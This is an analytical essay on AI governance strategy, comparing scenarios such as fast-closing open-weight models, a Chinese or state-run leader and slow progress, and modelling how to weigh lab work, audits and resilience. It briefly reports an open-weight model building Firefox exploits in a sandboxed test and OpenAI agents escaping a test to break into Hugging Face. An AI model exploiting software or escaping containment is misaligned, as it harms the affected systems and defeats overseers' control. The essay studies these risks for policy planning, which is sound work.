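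| Stockpiling protective equipment | Partly | Governments can buy what exists, but factories limit the rest |
| A universal flu vaccine or broad antiviral drugs | No | Research and trials take years |

Four months is enough for people who already have a fix and the staff to apply it. Critical infrastructure is the hardest case in computer security, and Anthropic said that securing it may take years, according to BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. Work on defences that take a long time to build has to start on the basis of a forecast, long before any model has the dangerous skill.

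### The Firefox test

In a November 2026 test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 compromised six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, which shows how far such skills have already spread. The model worked in a sandbox with no internet connection and used security fixes that had not yet reached users. An attack counted as a success if merely visiting a web page let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that the six versions came out between 17 September and 26 October and that the model took 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack.

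The test has several limits. It involved no attacks on real users and no security team trying to stop the model. All six attacks also relied on an unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October after Epoch reported it, so the same attacks should fail on later versions. The researchers spent about $100,000 on Chrome without success. Bogaart and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger model could change that, and that fixes for many other programs, phones and routers are also published before users receive them.

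Mozilla had also made unusually good use of its buffer, fixing 271 flaws with help from Mythos Preview, but an open-weight model still compromised its browser a few months later. The fixes may have prevented easier attacks, which the test couldn't show. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* predicts that defenders will win in the long run, because attackers lose their advantage once anyone can find every flaw cheaply. That may be right about finding flaws, but it doesn't help users who haven't received the fix. They would benefit most from a shorter wait between a fix's publication and its delivery. A browser that updates itself could probably achieve that within a few months, but an old router might never get the update.

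### Restricting access or building resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that knowledge of how to train capable models is already widespread, criminals can ignore licensing rules, and falling costs would force governments to monitor ever more people. If restrictions failed even once, through stolen weights or a cheaper training method, a society that relied on them would have few other defences.

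They also think restrictions create weaknesses. If most applications rely on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. With fewer developers, fewer researchers can study the best models closely. Measures against an attacker's later steps, such as controls on dangerous materials, work whether the attacker learned from an AI, a website or a textbook.

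In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan say restrictions can gain at most a few months. They point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet have become mainly defensive tools. They admit that such transitions can be painful, and give the example of 15-year-olds taking down leading shopping sites in the internet's early years.

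Governments may neglect resilience because it requires money from the legislature, cooperation between agencies, and effort from thousands of hospitals, schools and companies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by order. Concentrated development makes restriction look easier than it will be once the capability spreads.

Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* agrees that governments should prepare for a world where anyone can run a model like Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should put stronger security ahead of export bans.

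This case is stronger for hacking than for biology, because a software company can send a fix to millions of users and there is no equivalent for people's bodies. Existing defences may also fail more often if AI creates more attackers. If screening stops 99% of attempts and there are ten attempts a year, one succeeds every ten years on average. If AI raises the number to 100 a year, the same screening lets through an average of one a year.

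Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures by whether they would also help if superintelligence arrived. Early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would help in any case. More competition through open releases would strengthen a society without superintelligence, but they concede that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously recommend it for now, with a readiness to change course. Toner also limits her argument, applying it only to misuse and doubting that adaptation would work as well against AI takeover.

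### Does governing the frontier miss most of AI?

An October 2026 RAND publication argues that much of AI's power already lies behind the frontier, in millions of models, agents and applications that spread faster than governments can track. Machines can copy ordinary intelligence cheaply, run it quickly and give it an enormous memory. The publication argues that these systems can together do things no single model can, so rules for a few leading labs miss most of the danger.

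The numbers make this plausible. Stewart cites an estimate that chips shipped through 2027 could run between 30 million and 170 million frontier agents at once, or almost 2 billion agents that use cheaper models. Nobody knows whether there will be demand for that many. The RAND paper claims that a "distributed superintelligence" already exists, which is much harder to support, because many agents don't amount to a superintelligence unless they can combine their work into something far beyond human ability.

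The most dangerous capabilities may still appear first at the frontier. In AISI's hacking tests, the strongest models have always been closed. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released the previous December. Evaluators at a few leading labs can therefore warn others, such as hospitals and software companies, about a new capability before criminals start using it.

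The warning won't cover every danger, because some could come from clever uses of models that the labs no longer watch. Aspen Digital describes, for example, how Niels Provos made frontier-level hacking accessible by using a harness, the software that organises a model's work. Wide access also helps defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

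### A Chinese company or a newcomer in the lead

Only continuity has to fail here. Three or four frontier developers could still be well ahead of everyone else and make their own decisions, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would be in front.

If the leader were Chinese, safety staff at an American lab would lose their influence over when the most capable model appeared. They could still develop methods for the leader to copy, and if their lab were a close second, its restraint would reduce the pressure on the leader to rush. State laws would have less effect. California might claim authority over a Chinese developer that sold its model there, but it would struggle to inspect or fine a company with no staff or property in the state. The EU's AI Act would lose less of its effect because it applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

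The value of chip controls would depend on how China took the lead. Forethought thinks a Chinese lead is more likely if the country can make its own advanced chips, in which case withholding Western chips would hardly slow it. Today China is more vulnerable than the United States. According to Stewart, $15.20 of every $1,000 of Chinese final demand goes to chipmakers, compared with $5.70 in the United States.

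Toner told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there was very little agreement on what the export controls are for. That question would become urgent if China took the lead. The controls would have failed if their purpose was to keep China behind, but they might still work if it was to limit how many organisations can train frontier models. These models need hundreds of thousands of chips, while an older model can run on eight in someone's basement.

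Diplomacy would gain the most value, because no agreement on the pace of development could work without the leader. But the United States would have less to offer, so it has a reason to negotiate while China still wants American chips. Talks could start with misuse by criminals and terrorists. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue that began in 2019 explore whether their governments could coordinate against it. Both countries would suffer if terrorists misused a published model, whoever had built it.

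If a Chinese company took the lead, constitutional checks in the United States would not restrain it or the Chinese government. They would still matter at home, because a president could use fear of China to justify emergency powers. Building a field of AI safety researchers in China would become much more valuable, but that work would have to start years earlier.

An American newcomer would change the strategy less. State laws would still apply unless the company's revenue fell below a law's threshold. Chips, customers and many of the staff would probably come from the same places as before. But today's investors would lose money, and an evaluator that had an agreement with Anthropic would not gain access to the new leader through it. Evaluators also could not make agreements with every possible winner in advance. A law could instead require any lab to give evaluators access once its models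 reached a stated capability.

A newcomer might also have very few safety staff, which would make each one more valuable if managers listened to them. Staff at today's leading labs can prepare by keeping in touch with colleagues who leave to start companies and by publishing methods that a small team can use.

### A state-run project

If the American government took over the leading labs, development would become more concentrated, but officials would make the decisions. The claim that labs are in control would then be false. Fewness, continuity and lag could all still hold, because the project would probably use the same researchers, models and chips.

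The shift to government control could happen gradually. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was debating the best way to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kapoor and Narayanan point to the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a worrying example of official control. Both cases show that a lab's executives may not have the final say over its models, though neither made AI a state project.

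Safety staff would keep some of their value if the project hired them. They would know the models better than any official, but secrecy rules could stop them from warning the public, and those without a security clearance might have to leave. People inside the White House, the defence department and the congressional committees that oversee them would gain influence. Anyone planning a career for this case would do better to understand both AI and government than to build contacts at one company.

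State laws would lose most of their force, because American states generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations. A disclosure law might still cover a company that sold AI to the public, but not the secret models its staff built for the project.

Chip controls could still slow foreign rivals. At home, the government would control the project's chips and could refuse them to competitors, so it could use the same power to enforce safety rules and to remove the last independent developers. Diplomacy might become simpler, since two governments could make binding promises about their own projects, or harder, because neither would want foreign inspectors inside a military programme.

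Constitutional checks would matter more here than in any other case. Congress could create the project by statute, limit what it may do and make its funding expire every year unless members voted to renew it. An inspector general and the courts would need to see what the models do and what instructions officials give them. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that emergency declarations and executive orders bypass this sort of democratic control, so agreeing on the rules before a crisis would be safest. These checks work only if the people responsible for them are willing to oppose the president, which no statute can guarantee.

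Resilience would still help against accidents, leaks and foreign attacks. An independent press, fair elections and officials who refuse illegal orders might stop a government from abusing its own AI, but better-protected hospitals would do little to prevent that.

### Slow progress over decades

In slides based on the paper *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Models may improve quickly, but companies still have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. If he is right, today's leading labs would probably not keep their lead, because few companies lead a new industry for thirty years. The labs would not be in control either, since employers, regulators and users would make most of the important choices. Perhaps only a few companies could still train the largest models, but their lead would matter less.

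Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to an essay by the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI is changing the labour market slowly. He points to ordinary economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. This early evidence can't rule out a sudden change later. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that misuse can spread faster than useful applications, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first. Defences against hacking would therefore be urgent even if the economy changed slowly.

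Detailed plans for a single lab in a hurry would lose most of their value, as would shares in today's leading companies. Ordinary policy would become more valuable because governments would have time to clarify who pays for harm that AI causes, support workers who lose their jobs, protect a free press and prevent a few companies from dominating the economy. Clear rules can also speed up useful adoption. After American regulators set such rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly.

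A slow transition would also expose society to existing dangers for longer. If, for example, AI created a 0.5% chance of a catastrophic pandemic each year, the total chance would be about 4% over eight years and 9% over eighteen. Forethought raises this worry about longer timelines, although it weakly expects wider use of AI to do more good than harm. Slow defences such as new vaccines would be far more valuable in a slow transition than in a two-year one, because there would be time to finish them and many years to use them.

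Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about AI systems with aims of their own. They expect companies to give AI important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work, and they treat deception as an engineering problem. The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for this view because the agents escaped during a test, before anyone had trusted them with important work. It fell far short of a takeover, and the labs learned from it. But even in a slow transition, labs would need strong containment and outside evaluators.

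### How the interventions compare

The ratings below are judgements about how much good each kind of work would do if a given case came about, whatever its probability.

| Intervention | A few labs lead, soon | Many developers or open models | Chinese or new leader | State-run project | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety jobs at today's leading labs | High: staff are close to decisions | Low: other developers can ignore them | Low if China leads; medium if staff can join the newcomer | Medium: the project needs them but may silence them | Medium: their skills outlast the company |
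| Evaluators inside labs | High: small teams can cover two labs | Low: too many places to watch | Low in China without its consent; medium at a newcomer | High if Congress guarantees access | Medium: regulators can train their own |
| Safety methods any developer can use | High: a hurried lab can adopt them | High: many developers could benefit | High: they work whoever leads | High: the project faces the same technical risks | Medium: newer methods may replace them |
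| Agreements between labs | Medium: few members but weak checks | Low: one defector can undo them | Low unless the leader joins | Low: officials make the decisions | Low: ordinary law has time to work |
| State laws on frontier AI | Medium: they expose some incidents | Low: cheap followers fall below thresholds | Low in China; medium for an American newcomer | Low: states can't regulate a federal project | Medium: legislators can improve them |
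| Chip controls | Medium: the largest training runs need huge clusters | Low: finished models run on few chips | Low if China makes its own; medium for a newcomer | Medium: they slow foreign rivals | Low: rivals have time to build factories |
| Diplomacy with China | Medium: Chinese labs are close behind | Medium: both countries fear misuse | High if China leads; medium for an American newcomer | High: governments control the projects | Medium: inspectors have time to earn trust |
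| Constitutional checks | Medium: a president could take over a lab | Medium: several suppliers can still arm one leader | Medium: they limit emergency powers at home | High: one government holds AI and armed force | Medium: power may concentrate gradually |
| Resilience to misuse | Medium: the buffer is short but useful | High: nobody can recall published weights | High: a new leader may publish its models | Medium: it helps against leaks, not official abuse | High: slow defences have time to mature |
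| Shares in today's leading labs | Medium: they may fund safety work, but too late | Low: competition cuts profits | Low: another company takes the market | Uncertain: the government sets the terms | Low: a crash may come first |
| Training students and building institutions | Low: most would be ready too late | Medium: more places need expertise | High for a Chinese safety field; medium for a newcomer | Medium: oversight needs technical staff | High: the benefits last for decades |

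## How should people choose without knowing which case will hold?

People have to choose jobs and grants before they know who will build transformative AI, or when. They can still estimate how much good each option would do in each case, and weight those estimates by how likely each case is.

### A worked decision

Suppose someone is choosing between safety work at a leading lab, independent audits of the labs, and work on resilience to misuse. In the table, "concentrated and near" means today's leading labs build transformative AI within about five years. The scores are invented.

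| Option | Concentrated and near | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Lab work | 10 | 1 |
| Independent audits | 7 | 5 |
| Resilience | 3 | 7 |

Let *p* be the chance that development is concentrated and near. The expected scores are then:

- Lab work: 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*
- Audits: 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 2*p*
- Resilience: 3*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 − 4*p*

Lab work beats audits when 1 + 9*p* > 5 + 2*p*, which means *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. Resilience beats audits when 7 − 4*p* > 5 + 2*p*, which means *p* is below 1/3. Audits are best in between. At 50%, for example, audits score 6, lab work 5.5 and resilience 5.

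Audits are the best choice in the middle range, even though some other option would be better if people knew which case would hold. Someone who first decides which case is more likely and then picks the best option for that case would never choose audits. This mistake is easy to make because people often begin arguments about strategy by trying to settle what the future will be like.

Real forecasts fall in different parts of the range. The estimates here assume a 90% chance that today's leaders would build transformative AI if it came within about five years. Toby Ord gives a 20% chance of it coming that soon, which makes *p* 18% and favours resilience. A reader who commented on Ord's Forethought essay gives a 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research within five years, which makes *p* 45% and favours audits. Daniel Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance of expert-level AI during the current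 presidential term and 35% during the next, which makes *p* about 57%, almost exactly where lab work overtakes audits. The three forecast different milestones, so the comparison is rough.

The answer also depends heavily on the invented scores.

| Change to the scores | Resilience is best | Audits are best | Lab work is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 33% | 33% to 57% | Above 57% |
| Audits score 6 instead of 7 if concentrated and near | Below 40% | 40% to 50% | Above 50% |
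| Audits score one point less in both cases | Below 46% | Never | Above 46% |
| Lab work scores 20 instead of 10 if concentrated and near | Below 26% | Never | Above 26% |
| Lab work scores 5 instead of 10, because managers often ignore it | Below 33% | Above 33% | Never |
| Lab work scores 4 instead of 1 otherwise, because the skills carry over | Below 30% | Never | Above 30% |

A compromise option has to be good in both cases, and lowering the score for audits by one point in each is enough to rule them out. The "otherwise" column also combines very different futures. Audits would do little good if fifty developers reached the frontier, but a lot if Congress gave auditors access to a state-run project. Someone who thinks the first future is much more likely should score audits below 5 in that column.

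### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord argues in his Forethought essay that people should plan for the whole range of plausible dates. A minister who picks the most convenient forecast is like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is also a mistake, because only blunt emergency measures would be left by then. Ord told Wiblin in an interview that governments should hedge against early AI while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years.

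He uses "hedging" to mean putting somewhat more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks most governments and academics hedge too little, but he fears that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival.

The reader who commented on the essay agrees that the range is wide, but thinks most people should focus on short timelines anyway. The reader argues that work aimed at short timelines has more leverage and usually remains useful if AI comes later, whereas slow projects help less if it comes early. This matches the last row of the table above, where lab work is the best choice at 30% and above. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much the work aimed at one timeline would help in the other.

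A more extreme rule is to plan for the date by which there is a 10% chance of transformative AI. That date is 2027 for Kokotajlo and about 2029 for Ord, although their medians are eight years apart. Anyone who accepts the rule has little need to decide which of them is right. However, the rule ignores what happens if transformative AI comes later, which each forecaster considers 90% likely.

### One person and a whole field

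A person usually has to specialise, and personal fit can easily outweigh the differences between options. At a *p* of 50%, audits score only 20% more than resilience, so someone who would be 30% better at resilience work than at audits should choose resilience. Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

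Changing direction later uses up working time. If an auditor has five useful years left and would lose one to retraining, the new job would have to score 25% more per year to make up for the loss. The auditor should move to lab work only if *p* rises above 81%, or to resilience only if it falls below 12%. For someone starting out, the thresholds are 57% and 33%. A newcomer therefore has more reason to study the forecasts than an established expert, who can ignore most changes in them.

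A funder should support all three kinds of work only if each has diminishing returns. If every extra dollar did as much good as the last, a funder who put *p* at 50% should give everything to audits. If returns are instead logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of research, the best split is proportional to the expected scores.

| Chance that development is concentrated and near | Lab work | Audits | Resilience |
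|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22% | 37% | 41% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 30% |
| 75% | 42% | 36% | 22% |

Two people who put *p* at 25% and 75% would take different jobs, but two funders with the same disagreement would spend almost the same share on audits. Funders can therefore agree on much of a field's budget even if they disagree about which case is more likely.

With logarithmic returns, people should also consider how many others are doing each kind of work. If *p* were 50%, and 60% of the field did lab work while 10% did audits, an extra auditor would add about 6.5 times as much as an extra person in a lab.

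### Where the effort goes now

Nobody has published a complete count of who works on what. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other work. By its tables, about 110 of them worked inside labs. Around 100 did technical work at METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, which specialise in evaluating models.

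Commenters thought the figures for the labs were too low. In an estimate commissioned for Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included temporary fellows and people who report software bugs for rewards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said this estimate was also too low but wouldn't provide their own. Using 373 instead of 110 would raise the labs' share of the field to about 27%, so most safety workers would still be outside the labs.

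The money is more concentrated than the people. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though it counts some money twice and many of its figures are guesses. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half, so its view of the future strongly affects the whole field. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes one team that plans for transformative AI within a few years and others that hedge across timelines. Coefficient Giving is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and training in 2026, and had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity by September. Biosecurity is only one part of resilience, so these figures don't show total funding for resilience.

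Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, seems to contradict Ord. He says much current work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away. He counts policy research as slow work because it does no good until somebody persuades a government or company to act on it. According to an estimate in the review's summary, efforts to put safety proposals into practice receive less than a tenth as much money as research does.

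Ord based his judgment partly on how often people call for work on very short timelines, and he admitted that the full range of work is hard to know. He and Dickens could both be right if people talk as though AI is near but fund studies that take years to have an effect. Dickens had three months for his review and no background in policy, so his estimates are rough too.

Few people seem to study which future to plan for. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the field's recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. The field has grown so much that 6% may now be more work than 67% was then. A fuller count may come from a survey of organisations, staff and spending for the training programme MATS, described in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* (2026), but the survey was done just before most of this year's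 new money arrived.

### How a strategy can make its own assumption truer

If people expect today's labs to win and so give them money, talent and political support, the labs become more likely to win. Suppose *p* is 50%, which makes audits the best choice, but the whole field backs the leading labs anyway and raises *p* to 60%. Lab work is then the best choice, and the field appears to have been right all along.

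The scores measure how much good the work does in each case, not which case is better, so they can't be used to judge whether making the concentrated case more likely is good. Suppose a funder thinks the concentrated case is 20 points worse than the alternative. At a *p* of 60%, lab work scores only 0.2 points higher than audits (6.4 compared with 6.2). If funding lab work raised *p* by one percentage point, the harm would cancel that advantage (0.01 × 20 = 0.2). A funder who thinks the world is safer with few developers would count the same increase as a benefit. A very large funder needs to account for this effect, though one employee can ignore it.

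Donations probably do little to keep the labs ahead, since all $1.85 billion would cover only about two and a half weeks of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure. A bigger concern is that owning part of a lab might influence which policies a funder supports. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving will, by default, donate any stakes it receives in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants stay independent of those companies' success. The OpenAI Foundation, the second-largest funder on the list, owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has more to give if OpenAI does well.

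Talent is a stronger influence. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* cites research by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it lost them, compared with 2.18 for OpenAI and 1.17 for Google. Anthropic gave its commitment to safety as one reason. Its reputation for safety, which safety researchers help to maintain, may therefore attract people who make its models more capable. But an academic quoted in the article thought engineers were partly following whichever company had the most exciting model. Meanwhile, Coefficient Giving encourages lab employees to leave and start safety projects, and Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, describes a growing group who have resigned in protest.

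Favourable rules could have the largest effect, since they apply to everyone and can last for decades. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly promoting. To stop a training run under the bill, the Commerce Secretary would have to convince a particular federal court that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or accept independent evaluations.

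Such a law would strengthen the labs' control over their models more than it would keep out newcomers. This is a critic's account of a leaked draft, and it differs from the plan Amodei published in November, which would let states pass stricter rules in most areas. Safety advocates who help a lab with legislation should still check whether the bill would make that lab harder to stop.

### Signs that should change the plan

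The thresholds below are this reference's own judgements, not established standards.

| Sign | Recent position | Threshold | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag | 4 months on average in early 2026 | Under 2 months in two successive estimates | Rely less on labs withholding models, and put more into resilience |
| A new company takes the capability record | Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held it since March 2023 | A lead of more than 3 points on Epoch AI's index | Favour methods any developer can use, and seek access to the new leader |
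| Gap between the first and third developers | About 5 points in September 2026 | 14 points | Focus on the top two, and on preventing them from abusing their power |
| Labs' share of compute | OpenAI and Anthropic used at most about 20% at the end of 2025 | Two labs use over half, even at the low end of Epoch AI's range | Assume few developers in long-term plans, and regulate labs through their suppliers |
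| State control of a lab | Officials have intervened in releases but do not run a leading American lab | A government takes a controlling stake, appoints the managers or directs training | Move effort towards Congress, the courts and officials who oversee the project |

The two-month threshold for open-weight models is based on the timing of software repairs. On average, about 59 days pass between the discovery of a serious flaw and the publication of its details. If open-weight models trail frontier models by less than that, attackers could have an equally capable model before many users are safe. Waiting for a second estimate avoids overreacting to one unusually good release.

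A lab counts as the new record holder only if it leads by more than the typical error in a score, which is about three points. Anyone who had rebuilt their strategy around xAI's near miss in July 2025 would have had to rebuild it again.

Fourteen points is a year's progress at the usual pace. If the top two developers halved their speed and the third didn't, the third would need two years to close a fourteen-point gap. An agreement between the top two could therefore gain roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Mowshowitz noted in October that new models from Google and Meta might increase competition at the frontier, but he thought it was too early to judge them. Evaluators inside the labs should also say whether unreleased models would change the gap.

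If two labs used over half of the world's AI compute, everyone else combined could not match them. In Epoch AI's simple projection, OpenAI and Anthropic together pass half during the fourth year. Until then, a cloud company or a government could still help assemble a rival of similar size.

A single event is enough evidence of state control, because a government that takes control of a lab is unlikely to give it up quickly and may soon make its work secret. An order to withdraw one model from sale would not count, since the lab's managers would still decide what to build next.

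How much evidence a person needs before changing plans depends on their starting estimate of *p*. Someone choosing a first job with *p* at 50% should switch from audits to lab work if they see evidence that is more than 4/3 times as likely if development is concentrated and near as it is otherwise. They should switch to resilience if the evidence is more than twice as likely when development is not both concentrated and near as when it is. Nobody has measured these ratios, so people will have to use their own judgment.

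Two signs that seem to conflict can also appear together. The leaders could pull a year ahead of the third developer while open-weight models match older capabilities within weeks of one another. A funder should then pay for both resilience and audits of the leaders, because few labs would be building the most powerful AI and many people could misuse slightly older versions.
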